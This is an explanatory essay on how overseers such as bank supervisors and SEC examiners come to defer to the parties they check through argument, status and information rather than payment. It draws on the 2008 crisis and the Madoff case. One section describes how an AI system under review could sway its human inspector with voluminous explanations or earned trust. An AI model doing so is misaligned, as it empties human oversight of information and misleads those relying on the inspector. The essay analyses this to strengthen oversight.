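# How Overseers Are Captured by Argument Instead of Payment

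## What does it mean to capture an overseer without paying?

An overseer is a person or body that checks one party on behalf of another. Bank supervisors, food inspectors and auditors are overseers, and so are the people who test an AI system before its developer releases it. Scholars of regulation call an overseer captured when it comes to serve the party it should be checking. In the familiar version, that party pays the overseer or promises it a job. But an overseer can also be captured without receiving anything. It may have adopted the inspected party's view of the world, think too highly of that party to doubt it, or have no answer to its arguments.

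Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024), writing about environmental rules, call capture a simple concept that is difficult to define and therefore hard to diagnose. Part of the difficulty, according to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research body, is that there are no clear norms for deciding when influence is "undue". People can condemn a bribe without such a norm, but an argument is harder to judge because listening to arguments is part of an overseer's job.

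### Principal, supervisor, agent

Economists describe oversight with three roles. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports to the principal on what the agent did. When a couple hire a builder to add a storey to their house, the couple are the principal and the builder is the agent. The couple can't tell whether a steel beam is big enough, and plasterboard will soon cover it, so they pay a surveyor to act as supervisor and inspect it first.

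A couple who hire an inspector because they can't check a beam themselves can't check her work either. Her report that the beam is fine is useful only if she would have reported a bad beam differently. If her report doesn't depend on the beam's condition, the couple know no more than they did before they hired her, but they now feel safe. A legislature that sets up an agency to examine banks is in much the same position, except that more is at stake and a wrong report takes longer to discover.

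### Capture by payment

The best-known account of capture is about payment. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can do. An industry may want that power for a subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. In return it supplies the "votes and resources" a political party needs. Stigler gives an example from the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of payload if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

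Payment in this sense need not be cash. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can reward a congressman by sending business to his law firm, but would have to bribe one who was a physician. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify the article with the idea.

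In Stigler's account, the seller is a political party. The legal scholars Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence applied the idea to individual officials. As Kwak (2014) summarises them in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, capture exists when regulators act out of self-interest and therefore choose policies that an informed public would not support. Bribery is only one way this can happen. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funds, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, or an official may want a better-paid job in the industry. These are all forms of material capture, in which the overseer serves the inspected party because of money, jobs or other personal gain.

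If payment fully explains capture, the remedy is to change what overseers are rewarded for. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated American railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought preaching to the commissioners would do nothing. In his view, reform required changing the commission's political support and no longer rewarding its members for serving the carriers.

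### Capture without payment

Yet people close to that same commission had noticed early on that something other than reward might sway it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition. The older such a body gets, he wrote, the more inclined it will be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint the letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but warn that it records one interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence that the commission adopted that view. The letter is still a good statement of the idea, because Olney expected age and habit to change the commission's outlook, and his sentence about that change doesn't mention payment.

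Kwak objects that the purely material theory is incomplete. Even if regulators don't seek personal gain and simply do what they think is right, it doesn't explain where their idea of what is right came from, or who was around them while they formed it. Several writers have tried to explain this, and each has coined a term.

The term "cognitive capture" comes from the economist Willem Buiter. *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), a paper on the American, European and British central banks, describes officials who absorb, "as if by osmosis", the aims, interests and picture of reality of the industry they supervise. Buiter explicitly distinguishes this from buying, blackmailing or bribing one's way to control. The usual economic explanation of capture is that an industry has a concentrated stake in a decision, while each member of the public has little to lose and is hard to organise.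 Buiter prefers an explanation from social psychology and the behaviour of small groups. His term describes how officials end up thinking, and leaves fairly open how they came to think that way.

Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through unstated shared understandings. He calls it capture because it can produce the same decisions as material capture. On his account, overseers lean towards people who belong to their group, have higher status than they do or move in their social circle, whatever those people argue.

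Social capture, a term Kwak takes from Steven Davidoff, covers only the last of these, the people an official associates with. In Davidoff's account, officials "may believe they are doing their best" while the people around them shape their outlook.

In information capture, which Kwak reports from the work of Wendy Wagner, an interest group can get the policy it wants by sending an agency more complex material than the agency can properly sift. This is possible because American administrative law obliges the agency to consider everything that outsiders submit, and it does not require officials to like, admire or even meet anyone. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) similarly explains that officials who sincerely want to protect the public may fail to do so because regulated firms dominate the information that reaches the agency, which then adopts the policies those firms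 favour.

Deep capture, a concept from Jon Hanson and David Yosifon, is the broadest of these ideas because its target is society at large. An official may hold the industry's assumptions before she starts the job because nearly everyone around her does. Shapiro uses the term for the effects of political spending since the 1980s, which he thinks strengthened people's existing habit of blaming victims for their misfortunes and so made regulation look unnecessary. Deep capture is the hardest of these ideas to attribute to any particular inspected party, and the least relevant to a single inspector reviewing a single file.

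The terms overlap. A supervisor who dines with bankers and comes to think like one would fit Davidoff's, Kwak's and Buiter's definitions. Information capture differs from the others because it can happen without changing the supervisor's sympathies. Nicholas Bagley, whom Kwak also quotes, describes both ways an agency acting in good faith can be captured. It may rely on information from the firms and lack the means or the ability to review it sceptically, or it may come to see the world as they do.

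Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly. Regulation must repeatedly bend away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. An industry that merely benefits from a regulator's mistakes has therefore not captured the regulator. They also grade capture by the damage it does. In strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency and policy, while in weak capture the regulation still does some good, though less than it could. Kwak accepts that cultural capture does not always meet their definition. An industry may deliberately try to make its regulators identify with it, but the same pressures operate when its position is a plausible reading of the public interest. Osmosis seems to happen without anyone intending it.

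### Convinced or captured

Kwak mainly distinguishes argument and evidence, which interest groups may use without controversy, from nonrational influence. That distinction seems right but incomplete, because an argument can also persuade a listener who is unable to judge it.

In the surveyor's case, the drawings call for a beam 254 millimetres deep, but the builder has fitted one of 203 and tells her it will carry the load. He might then show her that the drawings allowed for a water tank in the loft, which the couple have since dropped from the plan. If she repeats the calculation without the tank and the smaller beam passes, she changes her mind because the reasons are good.

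Or suppose she never does the calculation. He has thirty years in the trade and she has four, he built her sister's house, and he seems to her like someone who doesn't cut corners. She would have asked a stranger for figures, but she changes her mind this time because of who is speaking.

Or he hands her forty pages of output from structural software that she has never used. She reads all of it, finds no mistake, though she would not recognize one, and signs. Economists call one version of this capture by sophistication, in which the overseer accepts an argument she does not understand because admitting that would damage her reputation. She may also sign simply because she is tired, or because she sincerely takes her failure to find an error as evidence that there is none.

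The couple receive the same sentence whichever of these happened, and she believes it in each case. But the sentence depends on the beam only if she redid the calculation. If she relied on the builder's standing, or on pages she could not follow, she gave the couple the builder's opinion of his own work under her signature, which is what it means to capture an overseer without paying.

Unlike a surveyor who took a bribe, one who deferred to the builder has no payment to remember. She has a belief, and usually a respectable reason for it, because the builder did give reasons. Kwak makes the same point about regulators, arguing that nonrational influences make it easier to adopt beliefs that already have a plausible justification, and then make those beliefs harder to give up. If asked why she passed the beam, the surveyor will talk about loads without mentioning her sister's house, and she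 may be sincere.

Even so, the beam may well be sound. Shapiro quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter as saying that a powerful group's support for a result does not make the result wrong. A surveyor who weighs good reasons carefully will also sometimes reach a false conclusion. Capture, as used here, is a defect in how the surveyor reaches her verdict. The harm shows up over many verdicts, because a surveyor who passes whatever this builder tells her to pass will eventually pass something dangerous. Carpenter and Moss, who are concerned with regulation as a whole, look for the harm itself and want to see it repeatedly.

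Whether a surveyor is wrong to defer depends on whom she defers to. Everybody defers to someone. No surveyor tests the steel herself, and Kwak allows that it may be reasonable for laypeople to defer to someone with a relevant advanced degree. If she can't follow the software output, she can send it to a structural engineer who has no stake in the job, and the couple still get an opinion independent of the builder, which is what they were paying for. They lose that if she defers to the builder. The distinction is harder to draw in real cases, because much of what any inspector knows about a bank or a building site comes from the people who run it.

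An overseer whom nobody could influence would not be ideal either, because they might miss useful information from the industry. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which capture is a shift in the regulator's preferences that the industry brings about through costly effort. Some of that effort only shifts preferences, but some also produces information that improves regulation, and the industry can produce more of this information when it has a chance of winning the regulator over.

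### An inspected party with nothing to offer but words

Suppose an AI system takes the builder's place. It has, for example, written software or reported on its own behaviour in a test, and a person has to decide whether to accept the work. Most of what Stigler, Levine and Forrence describe no longer applies. The system may have no money, no posts to fill and no votes to deliver. (The company that built it has money and posts, and an inspector who hopes to work there is an ordinary case of material capture.) But the system can explain its work, defend it, and answer each objection at whatever length the inspector will tolerate.

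A party like that can, at least in principle, use every route to capture that needs no payment. An industry group needs lawyers' and consultants' time to flood an agency with technical submissions, while an AI system can produce forty pages, or four hundred, at very little expense. It has no sister's house to its credit, but it may have a long record of being right, and an inspector may spend more of her working day talking with it than with any colleague. Sometimes it will also have good reasons, which she ought to accept.

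Carpenter and Moss's condition of intent is hard to apply here, because people disagree about whether an AI system intends anything. The answer makes little difference to someone relying on the inspector. If the inspector accepted the work because she could not follow the explanation, her approval gives no information about whether the work is sound, whether or not anything was trying to mislead her.

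## How did bank supervisors come to share the bankers' view before 2008?

For about two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, American bank supervisors mostly gave banks what they wanted. The Federal Reserve, one of these supervisors, let banks expand into the securities business. All four main federal banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements for structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank with less of it can do more business but fails after smaller losses.

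Kwak, who lists these decisions, calls the Office of Thrift Supervision perhaps the worst offender. It collected fees from the lenders it supervised and seems to have courted them by promising lax regulation, which is material capture or close to it. The other agencies are harder to explain, because many of their officials seem to have believed a respectable argument that free financial markets would put capital to better use and make credit cheaper and easier to get.

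The same argument could justify small favours. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, Citibank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant South Dakota's law applied to the fees instead of California's, because Citibank's card subsidiary was based in South Dakota. Twenty-five states took Smiley's side in the Supreme Court, which deferred to the OCC and ruled for the bank. An honest official could have supported the rule, bad as it looks, because a bank that can charge late payers has less need to raise everybody's interest rate.

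Kwak asks why the agencies kept preferring the industry's arguments when the opposing arguments were also plausible. He attributes this to cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. He doesn't claim that their decisions were clearly against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time.

### Identity

People favour their own group even when they were put in it at random or because of some trivial trait. Experimenters test this by sorting strangers into groups and having them share out money. In one study that Kwak cites, by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Lorenz Goette and colleagues found a similar effect among trainee officers in the Swiss army, who trusted members of their randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons.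 For an overseer, the trust matters more than the money, because if she trusts one side more, she will believe more of what it tells her without feeling that she is doing it a favour.

Kwak thinks the revolving door between agencies and banks gave financial supervisors this sort of fellow feeling. So many people move between the two sides, he points out, that they are really the same people at different points in their careers. An official meeting with a lobbyist can easily picture herself in that job. Most critics of the revolving door have a different worry, that officials go easy on a future employer. From 2009 to the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. That count comes from just after the crisis, so it gives an idea of how common such moves are but doesn't measure how common they were before.

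A supervisor's view of her own role also affects which arguments she accepts. Suppose one supervisor sees herself as a steward of efficient markets and another as a defender of the little guy. Although both want ordinary people to be better off, the steward will more readily accept the argument that late fees are really interest, because it fits how she sees herself. Before 2010, bank supervision had few defenders of the little guy, since none of the four agencies had consumer protection as its main job, and people who wanted to do that work rarely went there. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits probably arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

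He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive who had flown in from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," she said. She worked for the bank's regular supervisor, which kept a team in the building. This is a single anecdote without names, but it is a very clear example of an inspector identifying with the bank she was supposed to supervise.

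### Status

Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and then announced that some of them were "stars". The participants thought the stars had earned the title, though the experimenters had in effect chosen them at random. Everyone then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players offered the stars more. Kwak argues that even if they did so because they thought people good at trivia deserved more, or were likelier to reject a low offer, this would show status in one field carrying over into an unrelated one. In other experiments, high-status players did better in a market even though everyone could see that the status was random.

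A study by Eckel and Rick Wilson is closer to an overseer's situation because it concerns belief rather than generosity. Players in a repeated game were more likely to act on a signal when it came from a high-status player. Kwak also cites an example from anthropology of a society where the best turtle hunters are listened to more on public affairs, though nobody considers turtle hunting to be training for politics. People rely on status most when they find it hard to learn for themselves.

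Before 2008, finance had nearly every kind of status. Supervisors in New York and Washington saw at first hand how much money bankers made. Books and films had made the work look glamorous, even when they meant to satirise it. At one point, 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into jobs joined financial firms. Finance also had academic prestige, because winners of the Nobel Prize in Economics were among the advocates of efficient markets and financial innovation. In an interview with ProMarket, an economics website, Kwak described officials in Washington as "kind of blown away" by the rich and clever people from Wall Street, and inclined to believe whatever those people said.

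### Relationships

People behave better towards those who can see them. Steven Tadelis had participants play a trust game, in which one player must decide whether to trust another, and found that players cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they had done. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found the same effect among supermarket cashiers. A cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the cashiers who stood behind her and could watch her, but only if she often shared shifts with them. A supervisor who sees the same bankers every week is in roughly the same position as that cashier.

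In 2009, officials at the US Treasury invited the blogger Steve Randy Waldman to a meeting. He got nothing of value except cookies, but he left more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived, and concluded that they had corrupted him "a little".

Consumer groups can also influence an agency through relationships, but only if they keep meeting its officials. A coalition of campaigners can get a hearing while Congress debates a well-known bill, then lack the staff to visit the agencies regularly while officials write the detailed rules. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, guessed that more than 90 percent of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Those meetings took place after the crisis, when the public was unusually angry with banks, so it seems unlikely that campaigners had a larger share in 2005.

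None of the people in these experiments was regulating anything, and the stakes were small. Kwak also admits that these habits can't by themselves explain why supervisors relaxed the rules in the 1990s and 2000s, because people have always favoured their own group and looked up to the rich. He thinks the habits came to matter more as finance grew too complicated for officials to judge proposals on their merits, and as the gap between bankers' pay and their own widened. He also attributes much of the change to ordinary politics. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed people who had favoured deregulation long before they met a banker in an official capacity. He thinks cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand".

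### Models, leverage and mortgages

In its dealings over capital, the supervisors' trust in the industry went furthest when they let banks use their own models to work out how much they needed. The older international rules, known as Basel I, treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. If a bank had to hold $8 against a $100 business loan, it had to hold $4 against a $100 mortgage, whether the borrower was a surgeon or had no job. Everyone knew this was wrong. The banks had something that looked much better, a statistical method called value-at-risk. The bank feeds in past price movements and gets an estimate of the most it should lose on all but the worst days, for instance on ninety-nine days out of a hundred. (The estimate gives no idea how bad the hundredth day will be.)

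Kwak describes the choice facing an official who may not understand the mathematics. She could keep a rule she knew was crude, or accept a theory that nobody had tested in practice but that famous economists supported. It was reasonable to take their support as a sign that the theory was right. But once she accepted the models, she could no longer check a bank's capital with a list of its loans and a calculator, as the old rule had allowed. She had to judge the bank's own account of its risk, and the bank had far more people who could explain that account than she had to question it.

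Deferring to the industry's superior knowledge also assumes that the industry has it. Buiter, who had helped to set interest rates at the Bank of England, came to doubt that it did. In *Lessons from the global financial crisis for regulators and supervisors*, Buiter (2009) argued that when American home loans had been repackaged several times and a French hedge fund was selling the result to an investment vehicle owned by a German bank, neither buyer nor seller had any idea what the loans were worth. He thought the agencies that rated such securities were "completely out of their depth". Supervisors who adopted the bankers' view of risk may therefore have repeated a mistake that the bankers were making sincerely.

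In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a similar approach with the big investment banks it oversaw, letting them use internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion that a securities firm must keep. Kwak writes that this gave them more room to raise their leverage, meaning the amount they borrowed for each dollar of their own, though he gives no figure for how much of that room they used. In exchange, the banks accepted new SEC powers to oversee them. Internal models need continued questioning, but according to Kwak, who relies on a 2008 audit by the SEC's inspector general, the agency hardly used those powers.

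The third decision was the Fed's choice not to examine nonbank mortgage lenders for breaches of consumer protection law. These lenders made many risky mortgages during the housing boom, and some were owned by the same parent companies as banks. Kwak finds this decision hard to defend, because Congress had written the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 to cover mortgages with certain terms, whoever made them. Examining the lenders did not depend on models or difficult mathematics, but nobody at the Fed had the main job of worrying about borrowers. In his ProMarket interview, Kwak adds that hardly anyone outside was pushing back either. Subprime lending (lending to people with weak credit) seemed to be extending home ownership, which both the Clinton and the Bush administrations wanted.

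Supervisors did hear opposing views. In 2003 the OCC proposed two rules to free national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters and, leaving aside form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan. The OCC changed some details but kept the substance. Two years later Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, argued at the Fed's main annual conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, both criticised him strongly, and the Fed didn't change its policy. If academic status were all that mattered, Rajan should have had more influence, so it looks as though his listeners were also committed to what they already believed.

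### Jackson Hole, August 2008

At the Fed's annual August conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2008, a year into the crisis, Buiter told Fed officials that they suffered from cognitive capture. "The Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears," he said in his paper, according to a Bloomberg story that the finance blog Naked Capitalism quoted at length.

Buiter was mainly criticising how the Fed had handled the crisis since August 2007, and much less how it had supervised banks before then, though people now remember his charge a little differently. He thought the Fed had cut interest rates too eagerly, lent to securities dealers on terms that invited abuse, and made inflation worse. He blamed this partly on cognitive capture, but also on the Fed's fear of political interference, six technical errors, and its use of interest rates to fix problems in the financial system that it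 had better tools for.

The audience was unreceptive. Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, said the paper fired "a lot of unguided missiles" and wished Buiter had read some of the research on monetary policy. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman whom the organisers had asked to respond, called the Fed's performance "pretty good" under the circumstances. Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank, said much the same. Stanley Fischer of the Bank of Israel drew laughter by holding up a fire extinguisher.

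Naked Capitalism took the scene as a sign that central bankers were defending their own. Perhaps they were, but Mishkin also argued that research favoured acting aggressively. The economy collapsed within weeks, which makes it hard to maintain that the Fed was overreacting to signs of weakness. Buiter could have been wrong about that and still right about where the Fed got its view of the world. Naked Capitalism similarly allowed that the Fed might have reached the right policy even if it was too close to the industry. It added that the Fed could have checked what serving bankers told it against the views of former executives and independent analysts, but apparently hadn't done so in any organised way.

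### What officials said afterwards

Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, later used Buiter's phrase "cognitive capture" in a 2010 interview with the American commission investigating the crisis. According to Kwak, Turner meant regulators' tendency to work with a firm to solve problems when they should have been enforcing the rules on it.

The most detailed inside account of a supervisor's deference to banks comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw many of the largest ones. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to work out what the New York Fed should learn from the crisis. Beim spent the summer on this with eight of its senior vice presidents. Dudley had asked for complete candour, and the report was confidential until the commission obtained it by subpoena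 and put it on its website.

Beim's group concluded that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," a remark Beim put in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked him to take it out but offered no argument for doing so, and he refused.

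Beim's testimony to a Senate subcommittee five years later (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014) was more careful than that footnote. He said his group had found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found a great deal of what he calls the weak form of capture, in which a regulator doesn't strictly enforce rules that the industry dislikes. He said that every bank regulator had this problem.

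He described timidity among the New York Fed's officers, who deferred to their superiors as if they were in an army, prized consensus and were afraid to speak up. This is not quite what Kwak and Buiter have in mind. A supervisor who is afraid to speak up may see the bank's problem perfectly well and not share the bankers' view, but her colleagues can't tell because she sounds as though she does.

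Accounts also disagree about what made the supervisors timid. ProMarket's writer, using the same 2009 report, says that none of them seemed to have been motivated by material self-interest. Beim himself disagreed, testifying that he believed all bright regulators in mid-career had some hope of a good job with a company they regulated. His example was Mike Silva, one of the eight vice presidents, whom he calls conscientious and hard-working. In recordings that a radio programme broadcast in 2014, Silva told colleagues that he would press Goldman Sachs hard, then treated the bank gently when the time came. He had left for GE Capital in 2013, and Beim asked how the possibility of such a job could not have been in the back of his mind. The suspicion is reasonable, but Beim offers no evidence of what Silva was thinking.

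Beim's other explanation fits capture without payment better, and he had seen it happen as a banker. In 1979, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, he began dealing in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange one stream of payments for another. They were new, and few people understood them. About a year later the New York Fed, which supervised his bank, politely asked if it could send a team to have swaps explained. He spent several hours with them. He says they left with an elementary understanding compared with that of the bankers who worked on swaps all day.

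Nobody did anything improper that afternoon, and Beim says he was candid. But the supervisors learned about swaps from a man who was building a business in them. They also had reason to stay on good terms with him, because bankers who feel under attack will hand over only the figures they must, without explaining what they mean. Beim thinks supervisors defer partly because they need bankers to explain the bank to them.

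### Madoff's examiners

The best record of examiners meeting a man who impressed them comes from outside banking. Bernard Madoff ran a well-known securities firm in New York. He also ran an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about him and carried out two investigations and three examinations.

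The SEC's inspector general spent eight months investigating why the agency had failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people (SEC Office of Inspector General, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*). *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to the Senate, reports that examiners repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions, then either dropped the matter or asked him about it and accepted his implausible answers "at face value". In 2006, they accepted his explanation that his remarkable returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall (Los Angeles Times, *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*).

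Madoff tried to influence the examiners who visited his firm. In the inspector general's summary, which Talking Points Memo's *Madoff* quotes at length, two junior examiners from New York describe one visit. One called him "a wonderful storyteller" with an incredible knowledge of the industry, and found this interesting but distracting, since they had come to do business. The other noticed that he kept dropping the names of senior people at the SEC. Madoff also controlled whom they talked to. Once, a few minutes after an employee had begun speaking to them, a colleague rushed in and took her away on urgent business. When the examiners asked what it was, Madoff told them that her lunch had arrived, though it was three in the afternoon.

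A senior SEC examiner in Washington told junior colleagues that Madoff was powerful and very well connected, and they took this as a warning not to push too hard.

The examiners could have checked Madoff's claims without relying on his word. The shares he claimed to have bought should have appeared in the records of the Depository Trust Company, the central body that holds securities for brokers, and the company's answer would not have depended on how persuasive he was. The SEC did look at such records in 1992, but it got them from Madoff. He later gave investigators his account number at the depository and assumed that they would call on Monday morning and that it would all be over. He told Kotz he was astonished that they never followed up. In another examination, the staff drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for independent trading data, but didn't send it because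 they decided the data would take too long to review.

Kotz mostly blames inexperience, bad planning and a search for the wrong offence, rather than Madoff's charm. In two of the examinations, the teams looked for front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's order. The lawyer who did most of the work in 2006 had joined the SEC nineteen months earlier, not long out of law school. Kotz found no evidence that anyone who worked on these cases had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that affected the work, and he reached the same conclusion about an SEC official who later married Madoff's niece. His office also considered whether Madoff's reputation had swayed the agency's decisions, but his testimony gives no finding on it.

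Inexperience doesn't explain everything. Harry Markopolos, an outsider who had worked out that Madoff's returns were impossible, sent the SEC several versions of his analysis, the last with about thirty warning signs. The enforcement staff disbelieved him almost at once and turned down his offers of more evidence. They didn't fully understand his analysis, but Kotz found that they were also confused about basic parts of Madoff's business. If ignorance had been the only problem, they should have doubted both men about equally. Instead, they accepted the explanations of Madoff, who had sat on the SEC's own advisory committees.

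Private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Other investors had doubts but were reassured that the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud. He made sure they knew about the examinations and brought them up when a client hesitated.

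## How can capture be told apart from honest agreement?

A letter to the securities depository would have shown whether Madoff owned the shares he claimed, but no such inquiry could have shown whether the officials who relaxed the capital rules were captured or had heard a good argument and agreed with it. Both kinds of official attend the same meetings, write the same rule and give the same reasons for it. If every agreement with the industry is treated as a symptom of capture, no evidence can count against the theory, and a regulator could clear herself only by disagreeing with the banks, even when they are right.

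Kwak has often been asked how he can prove that cultural capture happens, including by readers who liked the idea. In a blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), he replies, "I completely concede the identification problem." An identification problem arises when different causes would leave the same evidence. Kwak writes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that it is hard to find data on, say, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

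Kwak thinks the evidence of capture is sometimes plain. His example is the SEC's investigation of ABACUS, a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had sold before the crash. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but others at the agency, including its enforcement director, opposed him. Reid Muoio, who led the team on complex mortgage securities, had written an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak calls this email the smoking gun because he reads it as sympathy for securities defendants as a class. Kidney had warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored these deals.

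But Kwak also says he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case. A lawyer would have advised against suing if he liked the defendants or if he doubted the evidence, and both may have been true of Muoio. The email is good evidence of how he felt, but much weaker evidence that his feelings decided anything.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars of regulation too often treat a plausible story as a proven one. If a man is murdered a few days after a bitter argument with his son, they write, investigators may reasonably suspect the son, but the argument alone wouldn't be enough to convict him. They want anyone who alleges capture to meet a higher standard.

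Suppose a critic alleges that banks captured their supervisors over the use of internal models to set capital. She first has to say what policy would have served the public, specifically enough to be proved wrong. Then she has to show that the rules moved away from that policy and towards what the banks wanted. Finally, she has to show that the banks intended this shift and that their efforts could plausibly explain an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss find that claims of capture very often leave out this last step. In this case even the first step is difficult, because a careful official might have chosen the models without any lobbying.

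Cultural capture has to meet the same standard, so growing faith in financial markets would not count by itself. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently far more common.

Their closest example to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the American market. But even there, they say, proof of how far the industry's own efforts moved policy "remains elusive". Philip Wallach, who reviewed their book, calls their definition of capture exceptionally demanding. If its own designers can't point to a case that clearly meets it, the definition is probably most useful for guarding against careless claims.

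Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gained by it. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give an example from the 1990s, when W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the limits because the cost of complying kept new competitors out. He may be right, but rules also survive because American government makes them hard to change, or because the public likes them.

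Statistics don't remove the difficulty. In his own chapter in the same book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter observes that several generations of researchers have found correlations between what agencies decide and what industries want, but few have shown that these correlations represent capture. An agency may be representing people with a legitimate stake in the decision, or reasonably taking account of differences between firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. When a drug works, its maker and its patients both want the regulator to approve it, so a run of such approvals would look just like obedience to drug makers.

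Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes Congress has passed. On that measure, the Fed's failure to examine nonbank mortgage lenders looks worse than its trust in banks' models, because the 1994 mortgage act applied to those lenders too. Comparing this conduct with the statute would show that the Fed departed from what Congress wanted, but not why. Carpenter agrees with Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that there is too little systematic work on whether such departures come from industry pressure or something else.

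It is also unclear who should diagnose capture. Carpenter thinks courts are badly suited to it, and that agencies' inspectors general have the right investigative powers but may be too busy. Academics could be captured themselves, since universities increasingly depend on corporate and government money, and Carpenter cites evidence from Luigi Zingales that business interests have influenced economists too much.

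Even neutral judges might disagree about whether an overseer has been captured. Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and what they assume would have happened otherwise. For example, whether someone sees capture in bank supervisors' failure to tighten the rules in 2004 will depend on whether they think the supervisors would have tightened them if left alone.

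### Could the Fed have gone wrong by itself?

The Fed might have made the same mistakes without bankers' influence. Alan Greenspan, its chairman until early 2006, believed in free markets long before he supervised a bank. If free-market ideology explains the Fed's conduct, officials who held it should have relaxed the rules whether or not they spent time with bankers, and they should later have been reluctant to rescue banks. The emergency lending that Buiter criticised fits the second prediction poorly. But it is only weak evidence against the ideological explanation, because an official can drop a principle in an emergency without having been captured.

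Abstract models are another possible culprit. The models that central banks mostly used for forecasting in those years had little or no room for banks. An economist who worked with one all day would have had nothing in front of her that moved when banks borrowed more. She might then have been as relaxed as the bankers were, but she would have learned this from her professors and not from them. (This doesn't explain her trust in value-at-risk, which the banks themselves were promoting.)

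Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay put more weight on organisational routines in *What Were They Thinking?* (2015), a close reading of the Fed's documents from before the crisis. They argue that Fed officials knew about many of the dangers but gave them little attention, partly because of how the institution ran its discussions and partly because it was confident it could deal with the aftermath of a crash. If they are right, preventing all contact between bankers and Fed officials would have made little difference.

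These explanations can all be partly true, and they can reinforce each other. An official whose model has no banks in it has more need of a banker to explain them, and one who believes in markets will find the banker's account easier to accept. There is also direct evidence that the industry tried to influence policy. Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel found that the lenders who lobbied hardest on mortgage issues also made riskier mortgages. This partly provides the evidence of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss want. It doesn't show that the officials gave in, or that they would have acted differently without the lobbying.

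### The same bank with a different examiner

A better test is to keep the inspected party the same and change the overseer. A bank's soundness and the quality of its arguments don't depend on who examines it. If the verdict changes with the examiner, something other than the bank must be affecting the verdict.

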